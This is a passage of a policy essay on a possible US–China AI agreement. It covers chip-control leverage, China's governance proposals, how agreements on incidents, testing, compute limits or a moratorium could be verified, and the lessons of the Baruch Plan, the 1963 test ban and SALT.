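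The main difficulty is that a Chinese official may accept that an agreement would reduce the danger from AI and still expect his country to end up like the Soviet Union. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They still want Washington to be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The most obvious such threat is to cut off chips.

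Either a threat or a better offer could lead China to accept a deal that keeps it behind the United States. Suppose China values being level with the United States at 100, permanent second place at 40 and falling far behind at 0. Without a deal, it thinks it has an even chance of drawing level or falling far behind. Carrying on is therefore worth 50, and it will reject a deal that fixes it in second place. If throttling cut its chance of drawing level to 30%, carrying on would be worth 30, and it would accept. It would also accept without any throttling if Washington raised the deal's value to 60, for example by allowing more chips into China.

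Both approaches depend on what Chinese leaders believe about their chances in the race. McGuire's observation that China thinks it can catch up supports both Anthropic's case for a bigger lead and Goldstein and Salib's case for a threat. Fear of losing control of AI would make a deal more attractive too, because continuing to race would then also risk disaster.

A threat works only if complying removes it. Bessent said the chip limits would stay, and many supporters want to keep them because they preserve the American lead. If China expects the same controls whether or not it signs an agreement, the controls give it no reason to sign. Washington can use chip controls to stay ahead or offer to relax them in exchange for a deal, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

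If the United States relaxed its controls, China might take the chips and break the agreement. Renting compute would be safer than selling chips because the supplier can switch it off. The United States could let Chinese companies rent more processing power in third countries as long as China kept to a limit on training. The November rule blocks large rentals, but its licences could also be used to permit them.

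Recent events don't clearly favor either side. Talks resumed soon after Mythos showed how strong American AI had become, as Anthropic might have predicted. But the same model alarmed Washington, so the danger could explain the talks just as well as the American lead does. The November rule increased the pressure on China, and Beijing responded by waiting, which it could do because it has leverage of its own. Mukherjee's *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine their own power* describes American control of advanced chip design and Chinese control of mineral processing as matching chokeholds that neither country can fully use without provoking a devastating response.

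### China's proposals

Chinese officials have called the American approach a Cold War playbook, and China's proposals would rule out most of it. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It also supports testing AI systems according to their risk and giving the United Nations a central role. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai.

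These proposals appeal to countries that have no frontier developer and don't want to depend on American permission. They also suit China. An international rule against restricting AI technology would end American chip controls and help Chinese companies catch up, and the initiative would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a more dangerous model. American officials therefore also have reason to suspect a trap.

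In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Amodei's plan for pacing includes coordination among companies in democracies, but with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

The Toda Peace Institute thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow for the dangers Amodei describes. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI, and to give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards. An independent body could then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give smaller states a say that neither the US nor China now offers them. The plan would still need both governments to open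 their data centres to a UN body, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

### What each agreement would have to verify

Ben Harack and colleagues examined several possible AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), on the premise that states may refuse terms they can't check. The amount of checking depends heavily on what a government could gain by cheating. Four kinds of agreement cover most of the current proposals:

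| Agreement | What each side must check | Whether it can today |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That the other government reports serious accidents | Partly, since attacks on outside systems can leave traces but accidents inside a laboratory may not |
| Shared testing | That the model tested is the one in use | Mostly for openly published models, but only with the developer's cooperation for closed ones |
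| Limits on pace | How much computing goes into training and AI research | It can find large data centres but not see what they compute |
| Moratorium | That nobody trains above the limit and that banned research has stopped | No |

**Incident notices** are the easiest to agree on because hiding an accident gives a government little military advantage. The September channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested serious physical or economic harm as a trigger, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

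Rivalry makes even accident reporting harder. An accident report may reveal what an unreleased model can do, so the reporting government has to trust the other not to use the information. Suppose an American laboratory's AI agents shut down a hospital in Wuhan. A quick call could persuade Beijing that nobody ordered an attack, but Chinese officials would want technical evidence, which might include details of the model.

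Shared testing would let each country check the other's models for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. Anyone can download an openly published model and test it, as an American government centre did with DeepSeek's models. A closed model is harder to test because its developer could show inspectors a weaker version. The two governments could begin by exchanging test methods, although a good test of a model's ability to design biological weapons contains knowledge that neither wants to spread.

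**Limits on the pace of AI development** would restrict what both countries want most. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. The chips would occasionally save a record of the model's state during training. The developer would later give inspectors its account of the training run, and they would repeat short sections to check that the results matched the saved records. The developer would find it difficult to fake an account without doing a similar amount of computing.

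*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods to verify compliance. These include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested. An agreement on the pace of AI development therefore needs years of preparation, which governments could begin before they agree on any limit.

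Amodei calls placing outside evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They could notice things that monitoring chips would miss, such as researchers using an unreleased model to design its successor. But an American evaluator at Alibaba, or a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, would be well placed to steal the company's methods. Domestic evaluators would avoid that problem, but then the other country would have to trust people it didn't choose.

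**A moratorium** needs the most checking because one secret project could defeat it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt led by the United States and China that would still allow people to use today's safe AI. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and how their owners use them, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. States can't monitor ideas by satellite, so the research ban would depend on people inside laboratories being willing to report violations.

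The size of the limit largely determines how small a cluster of chips inspectors must be able to find. Suppose a secret project runs 750 H100 chips, the number at which the November rule applies, at 40% of their maximum speed. It would need nearly 11 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about 39 days for one of 10²⁴. Inspectors would therefore need to find a cluster that small only if they were enforcing the lower limit.

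The November rule already requires data centres outside the United States to find out who owns and controls the companies that rent their chips. Washington wrote that requirement to keep China from using the chips, but the same records would help verify an agreement that included China. Both countries would have to allow similar checks in their own data centres.

### What nuclear rivals agreed on

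The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. Three of their negotiations show how far that distrust, the military balance and the available means of observation limited what they could agree on:

| Negotiation | Balance at the time | Main terms | How each side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | International control of dangerous atomic work | Inspectors inside each country | No agreement |
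| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Large American lead | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Instruments outside the other country | Agreement, but testing continued underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity | A freeze on missile launchers and limits on missile defences | Satellites | Agreement, but warheads multiplied |

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come before controls.

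The order of steps the Americans proposed would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, only the Americans would have known how to build one. This is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse. The American monopoly, the largest lead a country can have, didn't persuade Stalin to agree.

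The 1963 test ban shows that a country will sometimes sign an agreement while it is well behind. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union at the time. The treaty let both countries keep developing weapons through underground tests, so it didn't freeze that advantage. Underground tests were left out because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Tests in the atmosphere could be banned without inspections because they scattered radioactive debris that each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

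The new AI incident channel resembles the hotline that the American and Soviet governments set up in June 1963, shortly before the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had shown both governments how dangerous slow communication could be. The hotline gave them a faster way to communicate but didn't limit any weapon.

SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is the best comparison for a limit on the pace of AI. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was far behind and didn't accept. By 1972 it had roughly caught up, and it signed a freeze on missile launchers that let it keep more launchers than the United States. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

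These cases support Goldstein and Salib's view more than Anthropic's. The Soviet Union rejected limits that would have fixed it in second place, and accepted a freeze once it was no longer behind. A Chinese government that is six to nine months behind might likewise sign agreements on incidents and testing but refuse a limit that preserved the gap. Three negotiations aren't enough to establish a rule, though, and China can't yet match American chips with its own production, as the Soviet Union could with missiles.

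SALT also shows that when a treaty limits only what each side can count, both sides can expand what it leaves out. Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

A limit on computing would leave a similar gap, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that once needed eight times as many. To slow AI development for longer, the United States and China would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would argue again over who was ahead.
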